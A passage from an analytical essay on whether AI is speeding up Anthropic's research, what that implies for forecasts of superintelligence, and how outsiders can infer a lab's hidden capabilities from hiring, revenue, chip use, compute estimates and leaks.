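The earlier slope may have been unusually low. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score across all companies began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That was near the start of METR's baseline period, so if Anthropic was slow to benefit from whatever sped up the industry, some of its later gain was catching up. Anthropic's speed-up does look smaller when compared with other companies' models. 80,000 Hours gives METR's other possible explanation, that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced it was right.

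METR's measurements of public models don't show an equally sharp change. In January, METR found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If progress on those tasks had become twice as fast, the doubling time should have roughly halved. These figures don't contradict the AECI result, because they come from different sets of tasks and the newer one leaves out Anthropic's internal models.

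### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR was most confident that computing power had not caused the speed-up. Anthropic had been using more and more computing power to train its models for years. If computing power grows by the same percentage every year, it adds about the same number of points to the index every year, which gives a straight line. Computing power would bend the line upward only if it started growing faster, and METR was confident that it hadn't.

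This is compatible with Ord's point about Mythos. A company's computing power can grow steadily while its largest training runs come in big steps, and a fit that starts just before a big step will exaggerate the trend.

Faster growth in computing power has been ruled out, so the extra progress has to come from better methods or data. METR had expected to find little speed-up, because new improvements get harder to find and some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But 80,000 Hours says such causes do not explain well why the faster pace has lasted a year.

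The timing also fits AI, since the bend comes at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. One described people finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

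METR itself estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it calls this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, this estimate implies that it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The part of this argument that METR could publish doesn't establish the 80%. The 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found was about as large as Anthropic's and was still visible more than a year and a half later. Epoch AI links it to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, at a time when AI systems could do little research. A new training method can evidently keep progress fast for that long, so a year-long speed-up could have a similar cause. METR may have ruled this out using evidence the public can't see. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that the benchmark scores weren't METR's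 main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in.

### Whether staff are really twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In an internal survey in April 2026, the average was 4 times.

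METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People voted by emoji reaction, with little thought, and an individual's speed at a task doesn't measure how fast the company improves its models. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already argued in the spring that even the fourfold figure was very unlikely if taken literally. It would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI.

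But a twelvefold gain for researchers may be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, writes that a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Staff can speed up only the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed.

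Let *k* be the overall speed-up, and let *c* be the contribution that growing computing power used to make to progress, divided by the contribution from better methods. Total progress used to be 1 + *c* and is now *k*(1 + *c*), of which computing power still supplies *c*. The methods must therefore improve faster by a factor of

*m* = *k*(1 + *c*) − *c* = *k* + (*k* − 1)*c*.

For a doubling, *m* is 2.5 if *c* is 0.5 and 3 if *c* is 1, which matches Cotra's range. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, researchers must work *m*² times as fast.

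| Overall speed-up | Methods must improve faster by | Researchers must work faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 (METR's fit) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

In the table, the whole speed-up comes from faster researchers. Cotra allows for other causes and gets 4 to 9 for a doubling. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because a year of faster progress has used up the easier ideas. That figure is surprisingly close to what the staff say about themselves.

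The agreement is weaker than it looks because the result depends heavily on the inputs. If the true speed-up is 1.4, then by the same reasoning researchers would need to be only about three times as fast, and the polls would be off by a factor of four. AI might also help choose better experiments, as the TasteVal results suggest. If that made each unit of experimental computing power 2.3 times as productive, researchers would need to be only about three or four times as fast to double overall progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

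Growth in Anthropic's code output may also indicate how much faster its researchers have become. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate their gains from it, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Kwa reasons that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the output of useful code only so much. For instance, if researchers spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, even instant coding could at most double their output of useful code. A larger increase in total code would mean that AI was speeding up the other work too, or that staff were writing a lot of code they didn't need.

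### Anthropic's changing position on its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous AI abilities, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company's position on automated research changed repeatedly during 2026.

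In its February risk report, Anthropic reached a reassuring conclusion about the risks from automated R&D. It relied on tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model (METR, 2026). METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found this conclusion inadequately supported. METR judged that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing unsuitable. Its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the work.

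By August, Anthropic was estimating the pace of progress directly. Its public risk report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but only "roughly two" would have alerted readers that Anthropic might already have met its threshold.

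In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it told them that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the November 10 filing is based on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models, as the policy allows.

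Between August and November, the estimate moved from just under 2 to about 2. That change is well within the margin of error, and the threshold is 2, so crossing it doesn't show that anything dramatic happened inside the company in those three months. The change since February is more informative, because Anthropic went from asking its staff what a model could do to measuring how fast its models were improving.

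Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On November 5, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy. If the analysis gave the date and score of every model, outsiders could test Ord's reading.

### Forecasts that moved in November

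METR's findings surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris now puts the chance that a company will build it within a year at about one in three.

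The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario "AI 2027" described a rapid takeoff in AI research, revised its forecasts on November 10 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the highest chance any of them had given of it arriving before 2029 was 50%. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

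These forecasts are not independent evidence that METR is right, since an estimate of AI's effect on one lab's research was the AI Futures Project's main reason for changing its own. They do show how much depends on that estimate. In an earlier simple model from the AI Futures Project, the extra coding speed from AI, *u* − 1, grows exponentially until AI can take over coding completely. If *d* is its doubling time, then

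*u*(*t*) − 1 = (*u*₀ − 1) · 2^(*t*/*d*).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the current speed-up *u*₀ at 2, so the extra speed (*u*₀ − 1) was 1. The April survey's figure of 4 would raise the extra speed to 3 and bring the takeover forward by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 doublings. October's figure of 12 would bring it forward by about 3.5 doublings. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would delay it by more than 4.5 doublings. He took that bound from the bottom of a range METR had found in a study of AI-assisted work. METR thought the study's result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

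The most dramatic forecasts assume that each speedup in research leads to another. 80,000 Hours describes how two years of progress at the old pace, which now takes Anthropic one year, might next take six months, then three months, then six weeks. Those three steps total ten and a half months, and further halvings would never bring the total above a year. This is why Cotra can write that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. No real process can keep accelerating like this forever, so the forecast depends on how many steps occur before it hits a limit.

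Each step requires better AI to add research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or possible improvements would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and said it couldn't rule out much faster acceleration within six months. It was not confident in this assessment because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

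*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, lists METR's other reservations. METR may have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. But METR may also have underestimated it, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind real-world effects. For example, Anthropic's scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated, even as AI has proved theorems that no such test would include.

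### From faster research to AGI

There is strong evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though how much is uncertain. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has automated research. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, up from almost none early in the year, and people still supervised it.

Even if that quarter of the work had taken people no time, they would still have done the other three quarters at their old speed, so research would go at most 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75), not twice as fast. Most of the gain has to come from AI helping people with the rest, which is what staff told METR. Staff also reported early signs of AI working more independently in several parts of the training process.

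AI could go quickly from doing a quarter of the work to doing all of it. Benjamin Todd, in an extrapolation quoted by thezvi, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the remaining work may be harder to hand over than the first quarter was. It includes deciding which projects deserve months of computing power, and AI still has a mixed record at judging research ideas in advance.

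A fully automated lab would count as AGI for people who define it as AI that can improve itself without human help. It would not necessarily meet the definition in OpenAI's charter or reach Competent AGI on the scale from Morris and colleagues, because AI research is only a small part of what either covers. People often reply that such a lab could soon train models for everything else, which is plausible for work that a computer can simulate or grade but less clear for jobs where the results take months to arrive. An automated lab might design a better AI shopkeeper than Luna in an afternoon, but unless it relied on a simulation, it would still need four months to find out whether the new one lost less money.

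## What can be inferred without access to a lab

METR could estimate Anthropic's pace because Anthropic showed METR's staff internal records for 11 weeks. Outsiders without such access have to rely on what the labs publish or can't easily hide.

A published result gives a lower bound on what a lab's best system can do. When OpenAI's experimental model solved five of six olympiad problems in 2025, outsiders learned that it was at least that good at mathematics, but not how much better it might be or what else it could do. If a person helped, the lower bound applies to the person and the system together. Levent Alpöge, an expert number theorist, steered Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, so their computer-checked proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone, which might be much less.

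An upper bound on how capable a lab's internal systems are has to come from the lab's behavior, meaning things it would do differently if it had a much stronger system. Publications can't supply one, because a lab would announce nothing whether it was hiding a stronger system or didn't have one. If a lab had a system able to replace most of its staff who work at a computer, which is close to how OpenAI's charter defines AGI, that ought to affect whom the lab hires, what it charges and how it uses its chips.

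### Hiring and headcount

A lab with a system close to artificial general intelligence would soon stop advertising for programmers, accountants and support staff. Its remaining openings would be for people who do manual work, sign legal documents or deal with customers who insist on a human. Its headcount would level off while its output kept rising.

The labs are still hiring people for work done on computers. *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from the commercial job tracker FirstIn, counted 749 open roles at OpenAI on August 21, two weeks before the company released GPT-6 Astra. Some listings for software engineers and researchers were more than two years old, though these may be standing invitations to apply. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting specialists to stress-test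 its models, at salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s.

The mix of jobs is harder to interpret. In early March, research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, according to *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026). Those low shares could be a sign of automated research, but they could also result from growth in sales and related jobs, which rose in a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. That growth would lower research's share even if the number of research openings stayed the same. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none.

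Anthropic's revenue per employee looks more dramatic. It was $6.6 million for the past 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Heavy automation would produce a rise like that, but so would a popular product, because answering ten times as many customer requests takes many more chips but few extra people.

Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If both figures measured the same thing, the average engineer would still be writing 4.5 times as much code per day by hand as they contributed in 2024. Engineers are not typing that much more, so the two figures probably count different things. Neither is easy to convert into a number of staff replaced.

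A lab with a system close to AGI might keep hiring for a while out of caution, to avoid attention, or because recruiting takes months to adjust. Continued hiring is therefore decent evidence that a lab hasn't been using such a system for a year, but weak evidence if the system would be only a few weeks old.

### Revenue and prices

A system that could do an office worker's job would be worth close to an office worker's wage. In the spring, Todd used this reasoning to predict the rent on AI chips. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, then cost about $2 an hour, and he estimated that it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could replace someone earning $50 an hour, the chip would do $500 worth of work an hour, and companies would bid up the rent until much of the gap had closed.

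Chip rents had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. But the rise, from roughly $1.50 to $2, is far smaller than Todd's argument would allow, and ordinary demand could explain it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Prices for AI models have been falling. OpenAI cut prices on certain models to compete with cheaper rivals, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Price cuts show that the models on sale have close competitors, since a company selling the only substitute for a human employee wouldn't need to make them. But a lab could cut prices on those models and still have something better in-house.

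OpenAI's revenue is more informative because the company badly needs more of it. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2. OpenAI had also reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking.

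A company in that position would have strong reasons to sell a system that could replace office workers, at least to selected customers. It might still hold back a system that was too dangerous or took too many chips to run. The stalled revenue is therefore evidence against OpenAI having an AGI that is ready to sell, but much weaker evidence against it having one that it is holding back for those reasons.

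### How the labs use their chips

A lab with a very capable internal system might give it chips that would otherwise serve customers. Anthropic's spending looks a little like this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, up from about half. Anthropic made this shift while customers wanted more computing power than it could supply.

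Ordinary research could also account for the shift. Anthropic doesn't separate the chips that train new models from those that run Claude for its own staff. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that AI companies use most of their research computing on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. By contrast, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and research had a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

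Replacing a lab's staff might not show up in these figures. If Todd's estimate of ten workers per chip held for a system good enough to do the job, 530 H100s, rented for about $9 million a year, could replace all 5,300 people at Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if each AI worker needed 100 times as much computing as Todd assumed, replacing the whole staff would use less than 5% of that supply. A million AI researchers using that much computing each would need more than eight times Anthropic's supply, so outsiders would have a better chance of noticing a lab trying to multiply its workforce than one replacing it.

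Deals between rivals may be a better sign. SpaceXAI has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity into 2029, and Google has agreed to supply it with at least $114.5 billion by 2033. If either supplier had secretly built AGI, it would have better uses for those chips than renting them to a competitor. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. A sudden cancellation by SpaceXAI would be worth investigating, although the company might only have found a customer who pays more.

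### Output in unrelated fields and the quality of products

A lab with an AI system that could replace office staff of all kinds could enter a new field without first hiring specialists. Outsiders might see it publish a chip design, a drug candidate and a body of legal research within a few weeks, from teams with no background in those fields.

The discoveries labs have announced from unreleased models are concentrated in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Axios reported that Astra set new records on evaluations in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, but a high score on an evaluation is not a discovery. OpenAI also sought to hire people when it moved into new areas. In its job listings from March, before Astra, Denain and Hutcheson found 15 openings for a consumer device, 21 for custom chips and seven for robotics, including software jobs that could be done from home.

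A burst of results can also come from a large budget devoted to one field, as with OpenAI's 4,000 mathematics problems. A lab that wanted to hide a general system could publish in one field at a time.

Released products give similar clues. A lab whose AI could do the work of thousands of engineers should be able to fix its bugs and make its software easy to adopt. Yet in the year to March, the share of job openings for people who help customers use AI rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Reviewers disagree about how good the models are. After using more than 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on practical tasks, Latent Space judged that Astra belonged to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Epoch AI tested models on its own work and found none that met the standard of an employee.

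A lab's products can be worse than its in-house models for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of running a larger model for a billion users. A disappointing release is therefore better evidence of what the lab can afford to sell than of the best model it has trained.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Training a large model takes so many chips that outsiders can estimate how much computing went into it. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

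total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Peak speed is how many operations a chip can do per second in ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, which is less than one because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

For Astra, outsiders know only the number of chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying "~100K+" of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware, and describes this as the number of server racks. That can't be right, because each rack holds 72 chips, so 100,000 racks would have about ten times the computing power Epoch AI estimates for all of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Greg Brockman's wording, "more than 100,000 GPUs", is plausible.

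The other inputs below are assumptions. A Blackwell chip of this type can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilization | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Time | 60 days | 90 days | 150 days |
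| Total FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

The middle column multiplies 10⁵ chips by 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 0.35 utilization and 7.8 million seconds. The high figure is eight times the low one, although all three assume the same number of chips. A remark by Sam Altman suggests a long training run. On March 12, almost six months before the release, he said OpenAI was training what he thought would be the world's best model at its site in Abilene, Texas. The timeline *GPT 6* takes this to mean GPT-6.

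For comparison, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the same utilization, that comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle estimate for Astra's run is roughly 30 times as large. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which was for some time the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

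The same arithmetic limits how large a secret run could have been. Astra's 100,000 chips have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had put every chip it had then into one run for 90 days, leaving none for customers or experiments, the run would have been about seven times the size of Astra's. But OpenAI could have fitted a second run as large as Astra's into its research computing without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI has added many chips since, so the largest run it could do and the largest it could hide are both bigger now.

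### Tracking data centers

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips without relying on companies' own counts. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centers through satellite images, permits and company announcements. The images show how far construction has progressed and how much cooling equipment a site has. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment gives a rough idea of a site's power. Permits, such as those for backup generators, provide a check on that estimate.

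Analysts then estimate how many chips a company has from its power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the example of a company that adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of two chips, one needing 1,500 watts and the other 1,000. Assuming the company bought the same mix, it added 40,000 of each, with the first type using 60 megawatts and the second 40. OpenAI has disclosed that its total power grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, by 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

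Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing, and a building that is training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Estimates are also less precise when a company owns many businesses. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and other products.

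### What compute leaves open

The amount of compute limits the size of a training run, but better methods can produce a more capable model from a run of the same size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes a newer model that needed less compute than an older one. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. METR was confident that compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic.

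A lab that privately found a way to train three times as efficiently could make a run of Astra's size equivalent to one with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites would not detect this, because the lab would need no additional chips. Methods tend to spread, however, which makes a long advantage less likely. Epoch AI found in the spring that the best models with downloadable weights were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

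Compute estimates are good evidence against a hidden project with many times the resources of any known one, but weak evidence against a new technique that a lab has kept secret.

### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule shows how much each sign should change someone's mind. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) · P(*H*) / P(*E*).

P(*H*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, and P(*E* | *H*) is how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. P(*E*) is the same for every hypothesis, and dividing by it makes the resulting probabilities add up to 100%.

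In this invented example, a lab has a lead of about three months, a lead of about a year, or a secret AGI. For three months it announces nothing better than its public models. Then a new release disappoints, and revenue is a fifth below plan.

| | Three-month lead | One-year lead | Secret AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Chance of silence | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Probability after silence | 81.7% | 16.3% | 1.9% |
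| Chance of weak revenue | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Probability after both | 92.4% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

Silence barely changes the probabilities, because it is about equally likely in all three cases. Weak revenue is fairly unlikely in all three, but it is ten times as likely with a short lead as with a secret AGI, and only that ratio affects how far their relative probabilities shift. Someone who began with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% would still end up giving a secret AGI less than 3%.

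The result depends on the assumption that a lab with AGI would use it to improve weak sales. If the lab would keep the system hidden even when sales suffered, weak revenue would be as likely with a secret AGI as with a short lead. Replacing the 2% in the table with 20% leaves the probability of a secret AGI at 2.1%, almost exactly its starting value. People may disagree about the economic evidence because they disagree about what a lab would do with AGI.

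Other observations could raise the probability of a secret AGI. Suppose that after the silence, the lab's sales grew quickly but it stopped hiring for every job done at a computer. If the chance of this is 1% with a three-month lead, 3% with a year's lead and 40% with a secret AGI, that probability would rise from 1.9% to 37%.

Weak revenue, price cuts and a poor product launch may all have the same cause, so counting them as independent evidence would make the conclusion look much firmer than it is.

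### Would so large a secret leak?

Information often leaks from AI companies. The Wall Street Journal saw Anthropic's draft prospectus before the public did, and learned OpenAI's November revenue within days of the month's end. A data leak exposed draft announcements of Claude Mythos Preview. Given these leaks, many people doubt that a lab could keep AGI secret.

How well a secret keeps depends largely on how many people know it. Suppose each of them independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, another invented number. The chance that it lasts the year is 0.999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of people who know:

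- 90% with 100 people
- 37% with 1,000 people
- 0.5% with 5,300 people, Anthropic's whole staff.

If all 5,300 people knew, the secret would still have about a 27% chance of lasting three months. A lab can't replace most of its staff with AI without most of them finding out, so it probably couldn't keep that secret for a year. A small team with a promising model might keep quiet much longer.

The known leaks are also a biased sample, because nobody can count the secrets labs have kept. Many of the leaks concerned financial figures, which bankers, lawyers and investors also see. The Mythos drafts existed because Anthropic was preparing an announcement, and a lab with no plans to launch a model would have no such drafts to expose. Most Anthropic employees could use the company's Model 3, yet it stayed largely out of public view until METR's authorized report.

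A true leak might not be believed, either. OpenAI's president has said he thinks the company has reached AGI, and Huang has said that AGI "has arrived". An anonymous employee who said the same would add nothing without details that outsiders could check, such as test results or an account of which jobs the system had taken over.

### Whether a government has something stronger

Some people believe that the US government secretly has better models than any company. There is a precedent in cryptography, where the National Security Agency knew in the 1970s of a powerful code-breaking technique that academics didn't publish until around 1990. But that technique needed a few good mathematicians, whereas a frontier model needs a huge number of chips and people who know how to train on them.

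Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. By those figures, a run like Astra's would have taken about 2% of the world's supply. A government could in principle rent that much across several sites without its share of the market attracting attention.

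Hiding it in one place would be harder. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips would need 200 megawatts (about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling), enough for roughly 160,000 American homes. The project would also need experienced researchers. The labs pay them extremely well, and their colleagues would notice if large numbers left. Matching Astra would only give the government a model as capable as one that is already public.

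The rumor is no more plausible about China, at least for a single large site. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Governments are much more likely to be using the labs' own models, sometimes earlier or with fewer restrictions than the public, than to have secretly developed better ones. In March, OpenAI and Anthropic were each advertising ten jobs selling to government, some specifically for national security. An agency might still buy from them if it had a better system of its own, as cover or for routine work. A secret government lead would become a serious possibility if a site drawing hundreds of megawatts had no identifiable owner, or if dozens of leading researchers left for an employer they wouldn't name.

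## How far company and insider statements can be trusted

People who have used the unreleased models know things that outsiders can't learn from job listings and satellite images. But most of them work for the labs, and many own lab shares or have promised to keep the labs' secrets.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A lab that persuades people it is close to AGI can raise money at a higher valuation, sell shares, and recruit researchers who want to work on the best models. But legislators have less reason to regulate a lab that seems far from AGI, plaintiffs have fewer admissions to quote, and the public worries less. The big labs have both incentives at once. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments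 that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks.

A lab's claim to have a very powerful system might raise its valuation by promising sales, or lower it by prompting officials to step in. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that investors might value AI labs less highly if the government could delay the labs' most valuable products.

It is hard to tell whether AI companies' warnings overstate or understate the danger. Sceptics treat the warnings as advertising, because a product that threatens humanity must be powerful (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks they understate the danger. In a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he said many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound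 sensible" but express fear in private. Both could be right, since a chief executive may talk up a product to customers and play down its dangers to reporters.

Statements to shareholders deserve more weight than interviews, because a company can be sued over them. They can also qualify an executive's public remarks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that Dario Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down, but Anthropic said in its filing to go public that his call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". thezvi also notes that Anthropic is in a quiet period until December 14 because it is going public. This gives the company a legal reason to say little, so its silence in early December is almost no evidence about its models.

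### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause that made Microsoft's rights depend on AGI back to 2019. That year, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

The people who decided what counted changed over time, and so did the consequences.

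| Version | Who would judge | What the verdict would change |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's license would not cover the AGI system |
| 2023 agreement | Whoever applied a profit test of about $100 billion | As before |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel, once OpenAI had declared AGI | OpenAI's revenue-share payments would end, as would Microsoft's rights to its research methods and Azure's exclusivity for its programming interface |
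| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Under the original clause, the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide whether the company had reached AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. OpenAI had a large financial interest in their decision. The 2023 test was more concrete but had little to do with intelligence, and a very good advertising system could in principle have passed it. Willison cites reports that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to.

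The 2025 version, with its expert panel, came closest to a fair test. The agreement OpenAI (2025) announced gave Microsoft rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI, so Microsoft no longer risked losing everything. But the revenue share would continue only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Those research rights covered models "intended for internal deployment or research only", which gave OpenAI's largest corporate partner a legal claim to knowledge of its unreleased models. OpenAI would therefore have had trouble hiding an AGI from everyone outside the company.

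On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison interprets that wording as ending the AGI clause.

For the six months in between, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue by declaring AGI and convincing a panel of independent experts. It made no declaration, which is modest evidence that it didn't think it could convince them, although a fight with its main cloud provider would have been expensive even if OpenAI had won.

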